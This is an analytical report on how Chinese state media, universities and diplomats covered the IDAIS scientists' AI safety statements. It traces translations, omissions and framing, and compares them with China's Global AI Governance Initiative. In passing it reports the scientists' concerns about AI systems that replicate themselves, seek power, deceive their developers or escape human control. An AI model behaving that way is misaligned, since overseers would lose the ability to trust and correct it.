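# How Chinese state media and diplomats use international AI safety statements

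## The statements, the official outlets and the phrase "responsible major country"

Since 2023, leading AI researchers from China and Western countries have signed a series of joint statements on the dangers of advanced AI. The researchers warn that people could lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems, and that AI could help terrorists and criminals. They sign in their own names and ask governments to act. Over the same period, the Chinese government has promoted its own principles for governing AI worldwide, and Chinese state media have presented the country as a responsible power in the field. The two efforts overlap, since many of the signatories work at Chinese universities and laboratories and two of the signatories' meetings took place in China. The foreign signatories include some of the most respected computer scientists, and being associated with them is useful to any government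 that wants to appear careful with a dangerous technology.

### The scientists' joint statements

The statements come mainly from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to IDAIS, four people convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, began as a project of the non-profit FAR.AI and became independent in the second half of 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

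Most details in the table come from the organisers' pages. The Oxford dates come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunication agency, because the organisers released that statement only on 31 October. The London dates come from a Chinese-language Tsinghua University page, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Meeting | Date | Place | Organisers | Main demand |
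|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | The four conveners, with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and the Ditchley Foundation | Registration of powerful models, independent audits, a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | "Red lines" against AI that replicates or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or enables weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks |
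| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency agreements between states, safety assurance from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mandatory safety evaluations and verifiable global red lines, with an international body to coordinate them |
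| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society, London | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention by states of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The demands have shifted over time. The Oxford signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", in a text published as CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The London signatories concentrated on criminals, terrorists and lone individuals armed with AI, and mentioned loss of control as a danger further ahead. A government can endorse this view of the risks more comfortably than the London proposals, because it places the immediate threat outside the state. The proposals call for governments and developers to set capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, through "a legal compact rather than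 voluntary commitments alone".

The statements are not binding, because no government is a party to them and the signatories cannot commit one. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes such meetings as close to "track II" diplomacy, in which participants may know officials well but speak in a personal capacity. (Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.) Even a statement signed by governments may not change policy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the British AI Safety Summit in November 2023, but *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) notes that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories.

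Guest and colleagues expected the Chinese participants to have closer government connections, on average, than the Western ones, and thought that this might limit what they could say. Their example was the Beijing Academy of AI, which they called a quasi-government organisation funded by the central and municipal governments. The academy hosted the Beijing meeting a few months later. A Chinese scientist's signature is therefore some sign that the authorities tolerate the text, but not that they have adopted it.

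Guest and colleagues also advised organisers to meet on fairly neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and to avoid appearing to favour either the US or China. Holding two of the five meetings in China fits poorly with that advice, but it let the scientists meet senior Chinese officials and present the Beijing and Shanghai statements to them. The organisers reported that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but named none of them. In the organisers' Venice press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in making policy. He may be right, but he is a founder of the series and gave no example.

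### Who publishes what in China

The central outlets in the Chinese media system are People's Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee; Xinhua, the state news agency; and China Media Group, the state conglomerate that runs national broadcasting. Their editors answer to the party leadership, and journalists at other outlets use their wording as a guide.

Several Chinese state outlets use foreign languages to reach audiences abroad. China Daily began publishing in English in June 1981, expressly to convey official views to international audiences, according to Lyhne-Gold's *External Propaganda*. CGTN is the foreign-language television arm of China Media Group, and Global Times, a more combative paper from the People's Daily group, has an English edition. Local governments have also opened their own "international communication centres". China Media Project's *going global*,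 a running collection of articles, documents these centres down to the county level and inside a state oil company.

Commercial news sites and platforms are another layer. Private shareholders may own them, but they need state licences to carry news and work under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Sheehan writes that the regulator's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations", partly to stop politically sensitive content from spreading. When a commercial site praises China's conduct on AI, outsiders usually cannot tell whether its editors are following an instruction or trying to attract readers.

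Universities and research institutes also publish news, mostly about themselves. A typical example is Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which appeared on the website of an institute whose dean is Andrew Yao and names Yao first. A university press office in Toronto or Zurich would have done much the same. Tsinghua is a state university, and Lyhne-Gold reports that Chinese universities have set up working groups on external propaganda, so such a page is not wholly private speech. But pride in a famous professor is enough to explain it, without assuming that the party's propaganda department decided to publish it.

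A Xinhua dispatch is better evidence of state messaging, because Xinhua speaks for the central leadership and other outlets copy it. On 18 October 2023, the day Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative, Xinhua issued *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023), which consists almost entirely of a foreign ministry spokesperson's words. China Daily's website carried the text that afternoon. Its Hong Kong edition ran it within half an hour as *China launches initiative to address concerns over AI* (2023), and another China Daily site followed the next day. Counting articles can therefore mislead, since a search would turn up three that all came from one decision by Xinhua's editors.

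### External propaganda and discourse power

Chinese officials use the term "external propaganda" (对外宣传) openly. The word *xuanchuan* can also mean "publicity" and is less negative than "propaganda" is in English. Lyhne-Gold defines the term as official communication that promotes the party's agendas to audiences outside the People's Republic. After 1949 the party followed the principle of a "distinction between inside and outside" (内外有别), the idea that foreign audiences differ from Chinese ones and need different treatment. The party's external propaganda included foreign voices early on. Soong Ch'ing-ling founded the magazine *China Reconstructs* in 1951 to introduce China to the world, and invited the Polish-born journalist Israel Epstein to come back and help with it.

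A Chinese-language article in People's Daily that praises China's role in AI safety mainly addresses Chinese readers, so it tells us little about what Beijing wants foreigners to believe. But the line between internal and external propaganda has blurred. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese Discourse Power* (2023) uses the Chinese term "media convergence" for the merging of the two, along with their channels and oversight.

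External propaganda is supposed to win "discourse power" (话语权, *huayuquan*). DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) explains that the last character can stand for "right" or "power", so the term can mean a right to speak or the ability to make one's speech count. Xi used it in an August 2013 speech to propaganda officials, when he complained that Western media controlled world opinion and called on the party to "tell China's story well". Stella Chen's *Discourse Power* reports that at a Politburo study session in May 2021, he asked for international discourse power to match China's national strength and status.

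Discourse power includes setting standards as well as shaping a country's image. DigiChina quotes Wang Xiujun, then a deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration, telling a standards committee in 2016 that "whoever sets standards has discourse power". On that view, an official who helps write the world's rules on AI and an editor who places a flattering article serve the same goal. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reads the pursuit of discourse power as an effort to displace US power in the international system, whereas Lu Wei, the first head of the Cyberspace Administration, described the aim as equal discourse power for every country.

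### "Responsible major country"

Scholars often translate 负责任大国 as "responsible great power", while the foreign ministry prefers "responsible major country", which sounds less like a claim to dominance. *China's Global Identity* (Hoo, 2018) argues that scholars have underestimated the American role in shaping this identity, and points to Bill Clinton's call in 1995 for China to become a responsible great power.

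Chinese leaders took up the phrase "responsible major country" in earnest during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98. China declined to devalue its currency while its neighbours' currencies collapsed, and it lent money to the countries in trouble. Chen Zhimin's *International Responsibility and China's Foreign Policy* dates the embrace of the "responsible state" to the 1990s. The phrase thus began with costly actions that other governments could observe.

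In 2005 Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, asked China to become a "responsible stakeholder" and help uphold the system in which it had grown rich. His request sharpened a disagreement about what responsibility means, which Nordin and Smith describe in *China's Rise and "Responsibility" in the 21st Century*. Zoellick and many Western critics consider China responsible when it keeps and supports the existing rules, while others consider it responsible when it challenges unfair rules and promotes fairer ones. In AI, signing the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit fits Zoellick's meaning, and campaigning against "exclusive groups" in AI governance fits the other.

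Foot (2018), in *Chinese Power and the Idea of a Responsible State*, found that China's government had become more willing under Xi to decide for itself what counts as responsible. In December 2023 a central party conference on foreign affairs declared that China "has become a responsible major country", in the wording of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023). Xinhua's *Central conference on work relating to foreign affairs held in Beijing* repeated the sentence word for word. The Asia Society's *Xi Signals Firm Strategy but Flexible Tactics* (2024) explains that such conferences tell party officials how the leadership assesses the world. The phrase was therefore settled doctrine from then on. An editor who applies it to AI is following a party line that the scientists' statements did not create.

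The phrase can still reflect real policy. Foot cites interviews in which arms control specialists said Chinese elites had felt bound to join treaties in earlier decades because joining was part of being a responsible major power and would improve China's image after the killings of June 1989. China did join the treaties. A government that wants to look responsible may also change its policy, so evidence of its motive does not settle whether the policy changed.

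### *Anquan* and the Global AI Governance Initiative

Mandarin uses one everyday word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Sheehan warns that in Chinese documents it can refer to the extreme risks that Western researchers call AI safety, but also to cybersecurity or the control of politically sensitive content. For years party leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and he infers from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control. The scientists' own texts have the same overlap. Tsinghua University's published Chinese version of the London statement uses *anquan* in both "safety research" (安全研究) and "national security systems" (国家安全系统).

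Translators therefore have to choose between "security" and "safety". Xinhua's dispatch of October 2023 described the Global AI Governance Initiative as covering the "development, security and governance" of AI, while Global Times used "safety" in describing the same initiative. A foreign reader of the Global Times version could easily suppose that Beijing had adopted the scientists' agenda under its own name. Readers can tell which risks an official means only from the surrounding text.

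Xi announced the Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing on 18 October 2023, and China's foreign ministry released the full English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), two days later. Its short list of principles calls for countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products, and for all countries, whatever their size or social system, to have equal rights to develop AI. The Initiative opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' AI, which plainly covers American export controls. It supports testing by level of risk, a larger voice for developing countries, and discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. Under one clause, developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

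That clause is the closest to the scientists' position, but they were not its source. The Ditchley meeting opened only on the day of Xi's speech, and its statement appeared on 31 October. Sheehan traces the wording to a 2021 document by an expert committee of China's science ministry. The two agendas differ elsewhere. The official English text does not use the word "safety" or mention existential risk. The Initiative calls for AI technologies to be available to the public "under open-source terms", whereas the scientists in London singled out frontier open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, as a case where delaying release matters most.

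### Three claims that need different evidence

It is easy to slide from "Chinese media reported the statements" to "China gained from them". Three claims lie along that slope.

The most modest claim a researcher can make is that an official outlet covered a statement. A dated article from an identifiable official outlet proves this, provided that the researcher separates original reports from reprints and checks both the Chinese and English editions. Showing that an outlet did not cover one is harder because it takes a thorough search of the archive.

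To judge whether the coverage flattered China, the reader has to compare the article with the statement and check who gets the credit, which demands the article keeps, and whether it attaches the scientists' authority to Chinese policy. An article can also flatter China by claiming that others think well of it. Global Times quoted Gao Lin, an official at the Cyberspace Administration, as saying that international society had "recognized" the Initiative as a sign of China's responsibility. The quotation shows that an official praised China in a state newspaper, but it does not show whether anyone outside China held that view.

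Showing that the coverage makes foreigners think better of China requires evidence from a defined foreign audience, such as Kenyan newspaper readers or South-East Asian diplomats. Researchers need to measure how that audience judges China on AI in particular, and compare people who saw the coverage with similar people who did not, ideally in an experiment that assigns the articles at random. The volume of output does not show that it works, because the system can reward output that persuades nobody abroad. According to the South China Morning Post's *Why Beijing is struggling with its mission to 'tell China's story well'*, Chinese officials' performance typically depends on their appeal to the domestic audience and the approval of their supervisors.

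## How official outlets reported the scientists' joint statements

Official outlets appear to have given the scientists' statements very little coverage. A search of five leading outlets found only one report on the 2025 Shanghai statement, a short item on Huanqiu (环球网), the Chinese-language website of the Global Times group. A search of three of those outlets found no reports on the 2024 Beijing statement.

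| Statement | Xinhua | People's Daily | CGTN | China Daily | Global Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Not found | Not found | Not searched | Not found | Not searched |
| Venice, September 2024 | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Found: Huanqiu, 29 July 2025 |
| London, April 2026 | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

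Cells marked "not searched" do not show whether an outlet reported a statement, and a report marked "not found" may still exist. Chinese writers use at least three names for the dialogues (AI安全国际对话, 国际AI安全对话 and 人工智能安全国际对话) and another three for the Safe AI Forum, so a search for one name can miss reports that use another. Television segments and social media posts often do not appear in web searches.

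Official coverage of the scientists' statements appears thin. State outlets can publicize a text widely, as they did when China Daily's sites reprinted Xinhua's dispatch on the Global AI Governance Initiative, but none of the scientists' statements is known to have been publicized this way. Chinese readers could learn far more about what the scientists had agreed from university websites, especially Tsinghua's.

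### Beijing: one meeting, two initiators

The Beijing signatories set five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help, and they should not act to unduly increase their own power. They should not substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. They also should not be able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines.

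The signatories also recommended ways for governments to enforce these lines. They said states should immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers should have to show that their systems will not cross a line, and both developers and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted an international audit to assess each country's regulations, with access to global markets depending on the result.

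Chinese officials would probably find the audit the hardest demand to praise in public, because outsiders would be judging Chinese regulations, whereas the Global AI Governance Initiative stresses national sovereignty. Registration is less awkward because the government already reviews many AI products before they reach the public.

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counted 24 signatories. Its *AI Safety in China #13* highlighted Zhang Peng of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance because neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced systems. It added that the signatures did not commit either company to any safety measure.

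Two of the institutions involved published accounts of the meeting, a week apart. FAR.AI, then the parent organisation of the Safe AI Forum, published the press release *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) on 17 March. The release described the meeting as an IDAIS event that the Safe AI Forum hosted with the Beijing Academy of AI. It listed the red lines and reported that the scientists had presented them to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI.

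Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), whose dean at the time was Ya-Qin Zhang, posted its account, *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024), on 24 March. AIR called the event the "Beijing AI Security International Dialogue" and described it as the first high-level closed-door forum of its kind in China. It said the event was initiated by the "Institute of Wisdom", a literal rendering of Zhiyuan (智源), the Chinese name of the Beijing Academy of AI. It named Zhang Hongjiang and Yoshua Bengio as co-chairs and did not mention the Safe AI Forum.

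Both accounts of who started the meeting could be true, since the academy may have proposed a meeting in Beijing as part of a series the Forum ran. But someone who read only the Tsinghua page would think that a Chinese institute had launched a dialogue and foreign scientists had joined it, while someone who read only FAR.AI's account would think that a Western non-profit had taken its series to China and found a local partner.

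Each institution had a reason to give its own account. FAR.AI was describing its own project. The academy was not part of Tsinghua, but Tsinghua AIR's report on the Oxford meeting listed the academy's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, among AIR's visiting professors. The accounts could differ without instructions from a propaganda office. The English wording would also do little to promote the academy, since few foreigners would recognise it as the "Institute of Wisdom".

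More seriously, the Tsinghua page omits what the scientists agreed. Its headline says they signed a consensus, but the four sentences below it don't mention the red lines, the registration of models, the audit or the spending target. The page also translates *anquan* as "security", which could lead an English reader to expect a meeting about cybersecurity. By contrast, the British technology site Silicon UK put the red lines in its headline, *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*, and quoted the scientists' comparison with the Cold War.

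The Tsinghua notice does not praise the Chinese government or mention Xi's initiative. The foreign organisers were the ones who said that Chinese officials had "expressed enthusiasm". A state journalist could have used this to show that China supported the world's leading scientists on AI safety. An editor may have hesitated to print it because it would have made the officials seem to endorse an international audit, but it is just as possible that no editor noticed the meeting.

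### Venice: the whole text in Chinese

Six months later the scientists met in Venice to work on enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. They wanted each country's safety authority to register models, collect accident reports and agree on warning signs that would trigger emergency plans. Before releasing a model above a set capability level, a developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it.

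The signatories also wanted techniques that would let a state check safety claims made by AI developers and perhaps by other states. They suggested outside audits, software that records what a system has done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. As in Beijing, they proposed making market access depend on compliance.

On 18 September 2024, Tsinghua AIR reprinted *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), a report from Safe AI Forum's Chinese social media account, together with the full statement in Chinese and English. The translation keeps the penalties, the audits and the chip mechanisms. Its few departures from the English do not consistently soften or strengthen the statement. It has many experts expecting human-level AI "sooner" rather than "imminently", which is milder. But one passage drops "potentially" from the proposal that states check the claims of developers "and potentially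 other states", which makes the proposal firmer.

A state university was able to publish the scientists' strictest demands, word for word, on its own website, which makes a general ban on the subject unlikely. Editors at central outlets who wanted to cover the meeting also had a finished Chinese text to work from.

Tsinghua AIR did not repeat its March omission of the Safe AI Forum. Its Chinese page names the Forum and the Berggruen Institute as organisers, as does its English page, which uses the organisers' own wording. Because the institute named the Forum within half a year, carelessness or loyalty to a colleague explains the omission better than an attempt to hide the Forum's role in Beijing. The Chinese report does open with Ya-Qin Zhang, followed by the Turing Award winners who joined him, while the organisers' English account begins with Bengio and Yao.

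The Venice text also contained little praise of China for a journalist to quote. The signatories commended the intergovernmental summits in Britain and South Korea and the AI safety institutes that several governments had founded as a result. China did not present its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), until February 2025. The signatories did not mention the Global AI Governance Initiative. A writer who wanted to present the statement as a Chinese achievement would have had to add material from outside it.

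### Shanghai: the Huanqiu report

The Shanghai text of July 2025 concerned AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. Its signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine" their creators' efforts to control them. The organisers summarised the demands in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The signatories wanted developers to be required to evaluate advanced models rigorously, attack them in tests to find weaknesses, and monitor them before and after release. They called on the international community to agree on verifiable red lines and have an international body coordinate standards and checks. They also wanted researchers to develop systems that are safe by design, rather than adding safety at the end.

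Four days after the meeting ended, Huanqiu published Gu Yu's report (古雨, 2025), *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*. In the headline, "AI godfather" Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists call for advanced AI to stay aligned with human values and under human control.

In the first sentence, Gu names the hosts as the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Safe AI Forum and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The organisers say the Forum hosted the event "in partnership with" the two Shanghai institutions. Gu instead presents all three as equal hosts and puts the institute that Yao leads first. Gu also lists Yao before Hinton among the participants, whereas Hinton heads the organisers' list of signatories. These changes are small, and a Shanghai institute could well have supplied the list of hosts in that order.

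Gu's report states frankly that AI is quickly approaching human intelligence and may surpass it, and that existing systems have deceived their developers. It warns that more capable systems could escape human control or fall into the hands of criminals, with catastrophic results. The report does not reduce AI safety to content control or data protection.

The report, however, omits the three demands for compulsory evaluations, red lines and an international body to verify them. It mentions governments only once, in a general appeal to governments and researchers to keep AI under control. Gu assigned responsibility for the next steps to researchers alone, saying they "must unite" to keep AI under human control and in line with human values. A Huanqiu reader would learn that eminent scientists were worried, but not that they wanted states to impose requirements on AI companies or submit to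 outside checks.

Gu's summary of the earlier Beijing statement changes its meaning more. According to Gu, the scientists chiefly called on industry to put a *jinguzhou* (紧箍咒) on AI to prevent its misuse. The word refers to the spell in the novel *Journey to the West* that tightens a golden band around the Monkey King's head whenever he misbehaves. The signatories did want to restrain developers, but they addressed governments first, calling for registration, an audit and conditions on market access. Most of their red lines concern what an AI system might do by itself, such as copying itself, seeking power or deceiving its makers, rather than what people might do with it.

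The summary also lets Gu present Beijing as being about misuse and Shanghai as being about control. That contrast supports the report's claim that the Shanghai scientists were issuing their call "for the first time". The wording may have been new, since it closely follows the subtitle of the statement's Chinese version, but the concern was older. The first statement in the series, as CHAI published it in 2023, already contained a warning that future systems might "escape human control altogether".

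Gu may not have made these changes. A day earlier, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) had used almost the same sentence, including the claim to be first. The article was an interview with Yao that mentioned the statement in one sentence, published by Yicai, a business news outlet that belongs to the state-owned Shanghai Media Group. Both journalists probably worked from the same press material. If so, its writer may have left out the demands before Huanqiu's editors saw the text. The demands could still be published on Chinese platforms. *WAIC 2025*, an English-language post by an account on the commercial site NetEase, kept all three.

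Huanqiu's report offers local prestige, with a Chinese institute at the head of the hosts and a "consensus" named after Shanghai. It does not praise China or mention the Chinese government, Xi Jinping or the Global AI Governance Initiative, and it does not use the phrase "responsible major country". Its readers are mostly Chinese because it is in Chinese, so it can have done little by itself for the country's image abroad.

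Yao's praise was more direct, but it was for Shanghai. Jin quoted Yao, who was born there, as telling Yicai that the city had the right timing, location and people for work on AI safety governance. Yao thought it could attract experts from overseas and become one of the world's most important centres for such work. This was the personal opinion of someone who had signed the statement, not part of the statement itself. Yao leads a research institute in Shanghai and had an obvious interest in the city's success. The timing also suited the authorities, who two days earlier had proposed a global AI cooperation organisation that would probably be based in Shanghai.

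In the same interview, Yao gave a scientific reason for concern, which Jin kept. Designers of traditional algorithms can often prove that their methods work as intended. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, has no comparable theoretical guarantee, and Yao argued that this made safety research even more important.

On 24 July, while the dialogue was still in session, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) described the guests as experts attending a different event, the World AI Conference (WAIC), which opened two days later. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Yao also attended the meeting and that the official readouts of Hinton's meetings in China do not specify which risks the participants discussed. It is unclear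 whether Chen was among the unnamed senior officials to whom the scientists presented their statement.

### London: "statement" or "declaration"?

The London signatories wrote that leading AI jurisdictions, "the US and China in particular", have a special responsibility to coordinate against AI-enabled attacks. They wanted both countries, and others with strong AI industries, to build their own capacity to test advanced systems for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and related material, to prevent people from buying the parts of a dangerous pathogen.

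Tsinghua University again made the full text available to Chinese readers. On 27 May 2026, more than five weeks after the meeting, it published the statement in English and in an official Chinese translation, and credited both organisers. The translation keeps the sentence about the US and China, the delayed release of dangerous models and the call for binding rules, but it changes two figures. The trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake in the English text become hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. Someone probably miscounted the zeros, since a censor would have had little reason to lower the first figure and raise the second.

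The shorter English article that Tsinghua University published a week later left out more. It reported the signatories' appeal to states, their warning about the year ahead and their concern about loss of control. The priorities it mentioned were protecting critical infrastructure, strengthening safeguards and improving evaluation. It did not mention delayed releases, the legal compact, DNA screening or the special responsibility of the US and China, although it linked to the organisers' page. Any government could accept most of the remaining advice without changing its policies.

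The English article also uses the title "IDAIS London Declaration", which was probably Tsinghua's choice and not the organisers'. The organisers call each of the four earlier texts a "statement", and even the Tsinghua article switches to "consensus statement" in its third paragraph. Tsinghua's Chinese page uses *shengming* (声明), which is usually translated as "statement". "Declaration" is still defensible, since the 1984 Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a *shengming* in Chinese. But the word also recalls the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed, and a hurried reader might think they had signed the London text too.

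Neither Tsinghua page praises China's policy, though both give prominence to Tsinghua's professors.

### Where state media placed their praise

Official outlets had good opportunities to use the statements to show that China was responsible. One was a People's Daily (2024) commentary on that year's WAIC, published in July. The writer argued that China's part in global AI governance showed "its role as a responsible major country", and repeated the phrase in the closing paragraph. As evidence, the writer cited the conference itself, Xi's initiative and a UN resolution on AI capacity-building that China had led, with the support of more than 140 countries. The writer did not mention the red lines that leading scientists had agreed on in Beijing four months earlier.

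The pattern was similar a year later, just after the Shanghai statement. China Daily's 28 July editorial, *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025), credited Xi with "contributing China's wisdom" on how to develop and govern AI. Ten days later, *Building global solidarity to advance AI for good* (He Yin, 2025) called WAIC "a major step" in advancing Xi's initiative. He Yin is a pen name that People's Daily uses for commentaries on international affairs.

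In each case the writer credited a Chinese state event or document. The scientists' statements are less convenient to cite because they came from a series run by a foreign non-profit and contain demands that China has not accepted. An editor can praise Xi's initiative without explaining why China has not agreed to an international audit of its AI rules.

China Daily covers joint work by Chinese and foreign experts. In January 2026, *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang Yunbi, 2026) reported that scholars from China, the United States and other countries had called for an international consensus on guardrails for AI. The IDAIS statements cover a similar subject, so the subject is not off limits for the newspaper. On 16 April, the day before the London meeting opened, China Daily reported on a governance initiative by Chinese scientific and technological associations.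 The associations praised China in their text for having "consistently advocated balancing development and security", whereas the London signatories assigned China a duty instead of praising it.

A few examples cannot prove that editors choose stories on this basis, but they show that Chinese state media called China a responsible AI power without relying on the scientists' statements, in weeks when a new statement was available.

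### The Shanghai Consensus and the Shanghai Declaration

Readers can easily give the scientists' statements more official weight than they have, because their names resemble those of government documents. The scientists' "Shanghai Consensus" (上海共识) of July 2025, for example, has a name similar to that of the "Shanghai Declaration" (上海宣言), which came out of WAIC in July 2024. According to Concordia AI, the Declaration was announced by Chen Jining, the party secretary who later received Hinton.

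The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) puts development first, with an opening section on research, industry, data, training and the right of every country to develop AI without discrimination. Safety follows, and mostly means personal data protection, cybersecurity, and measures against disinformation and criminal misuse. The declaration also proposes testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping human decision-making and supervision as the basis of governance. It does not mention red lines, catastrophic risks or AI that escapes human control. It calls on countries to respect one another's "economic and social systems" and makes the United Nations the main channel for cooperation.

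Both texts support cooperation between countries and testing of developers' systems. But the scientists signed theirs by name, whereas the declaration is written on behalf of an unspecified "we" and has no list of signatories. Someone who confuses the two could conclude that the Chinese government had endorsed verifiable red lines, or that Hinton and Bengio had signed a text about equal rights to develop AI.

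The "consensus" titles in official outlets came from the statements' own Chinese versions. As Concordia AI pointed out, the Beijing text was titled "Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence" in English and "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus" in Chinese from the start. Similarly, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* is the "Venice Consensus" in the official Chinese translation. The Chinese titles add the city, which makes a statement named after a Chinese city sound like state policy, and "Beijing Consensus" was already a common label for China's economic model.

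State media also use "consensus" freely in coverage of the government's own conference. China Daily headlined its article on the opening of WAIC 2024 *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). At the close of WAIC 2025, five days after the scientists' dialogue ended in the same city, China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reported that Chinese and foreign experts had "reached a consensus" on coordinating AI governance. The article was about discussions at the conference, but a reader who had heard of the Shanghai Consensus could easily take it for a report on the scientists' text, especially as WAIC also issued an action plan on AI governance that week.

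Jin's article for Yicai placed the Shanghai Consensus "during the WAIC", but the scientists had finished on 25 July, the day before the conference opened. The mistake is understandable, because several of them then spoke at WAIC, but it makes an independent statement look like a product of the state's conference. Writers outside China have made similar mistakes. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, placed the first dialogue at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI summit. The scientists had met at Ditchley Park, about forty miles away.

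## How the foreign ministry links AI safety to the Global AI Governance Initiative

Chinese diplomats rarely discuss the dangers of AI without promoting a Chinese proposal in the same speech. The proposal is usually the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, or the UN resolution, action plan or international organisation that the foreign ministry has since built on it. The ministry has repeated this message for three years, but it became harder to maintain in September 2026, when American AI executives called for a slowdown and China and the US were preparing to discuss AI directly.

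### From the Initiative to the Action Plan

The spokesperson who presented the Initiative in 2023 told Xinhua that AI brought "hard-to-predict risks and challenges". The spokesperson also described the Initiative as part of three of Xi's broader foreign policy programmes, on development, security and civilisation. When Xi proposed a Global Governance Initiative in 2025, diplomats connected AI to that too. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) shows Shen citing the Global Governance Initiative in a discussion of military AI.

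In 2024 the ministry concentrated on developing countries. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution that July on helping countries build up their AI capacity, and China followed it with an action plan in September. Lin Jian, a ministry spokesperson, presented the plan at a briefing that the ministry published in Chinese and English as *【双语】外交部例行记者会 / MFA Regular Press Conference (2024年9月26日)* (2024). The day before the briefing, China and Zambia had hosted a meeting on AI capacity building at the UN in New York. The plan covers infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety, in that order.

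Chinese diplomats took the same message to bodies with narrower concerns, such as the OPCW, which enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The obvious danger there is that AI could help someone make such a weapon, and the scientists in Beijing had drawn a red line against that in March 2024. In October 2024, in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言* (2024), China's delegation warned against misuse of AI in general terms, but it began with Xi's Initiative, the UN resolution and the plan for developing countries. A year later, in *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, the delegation called China a "responsible participant" in AI governance and cited a course in Shanghai where China and the OPCW had trained 39 people from 28 countries.

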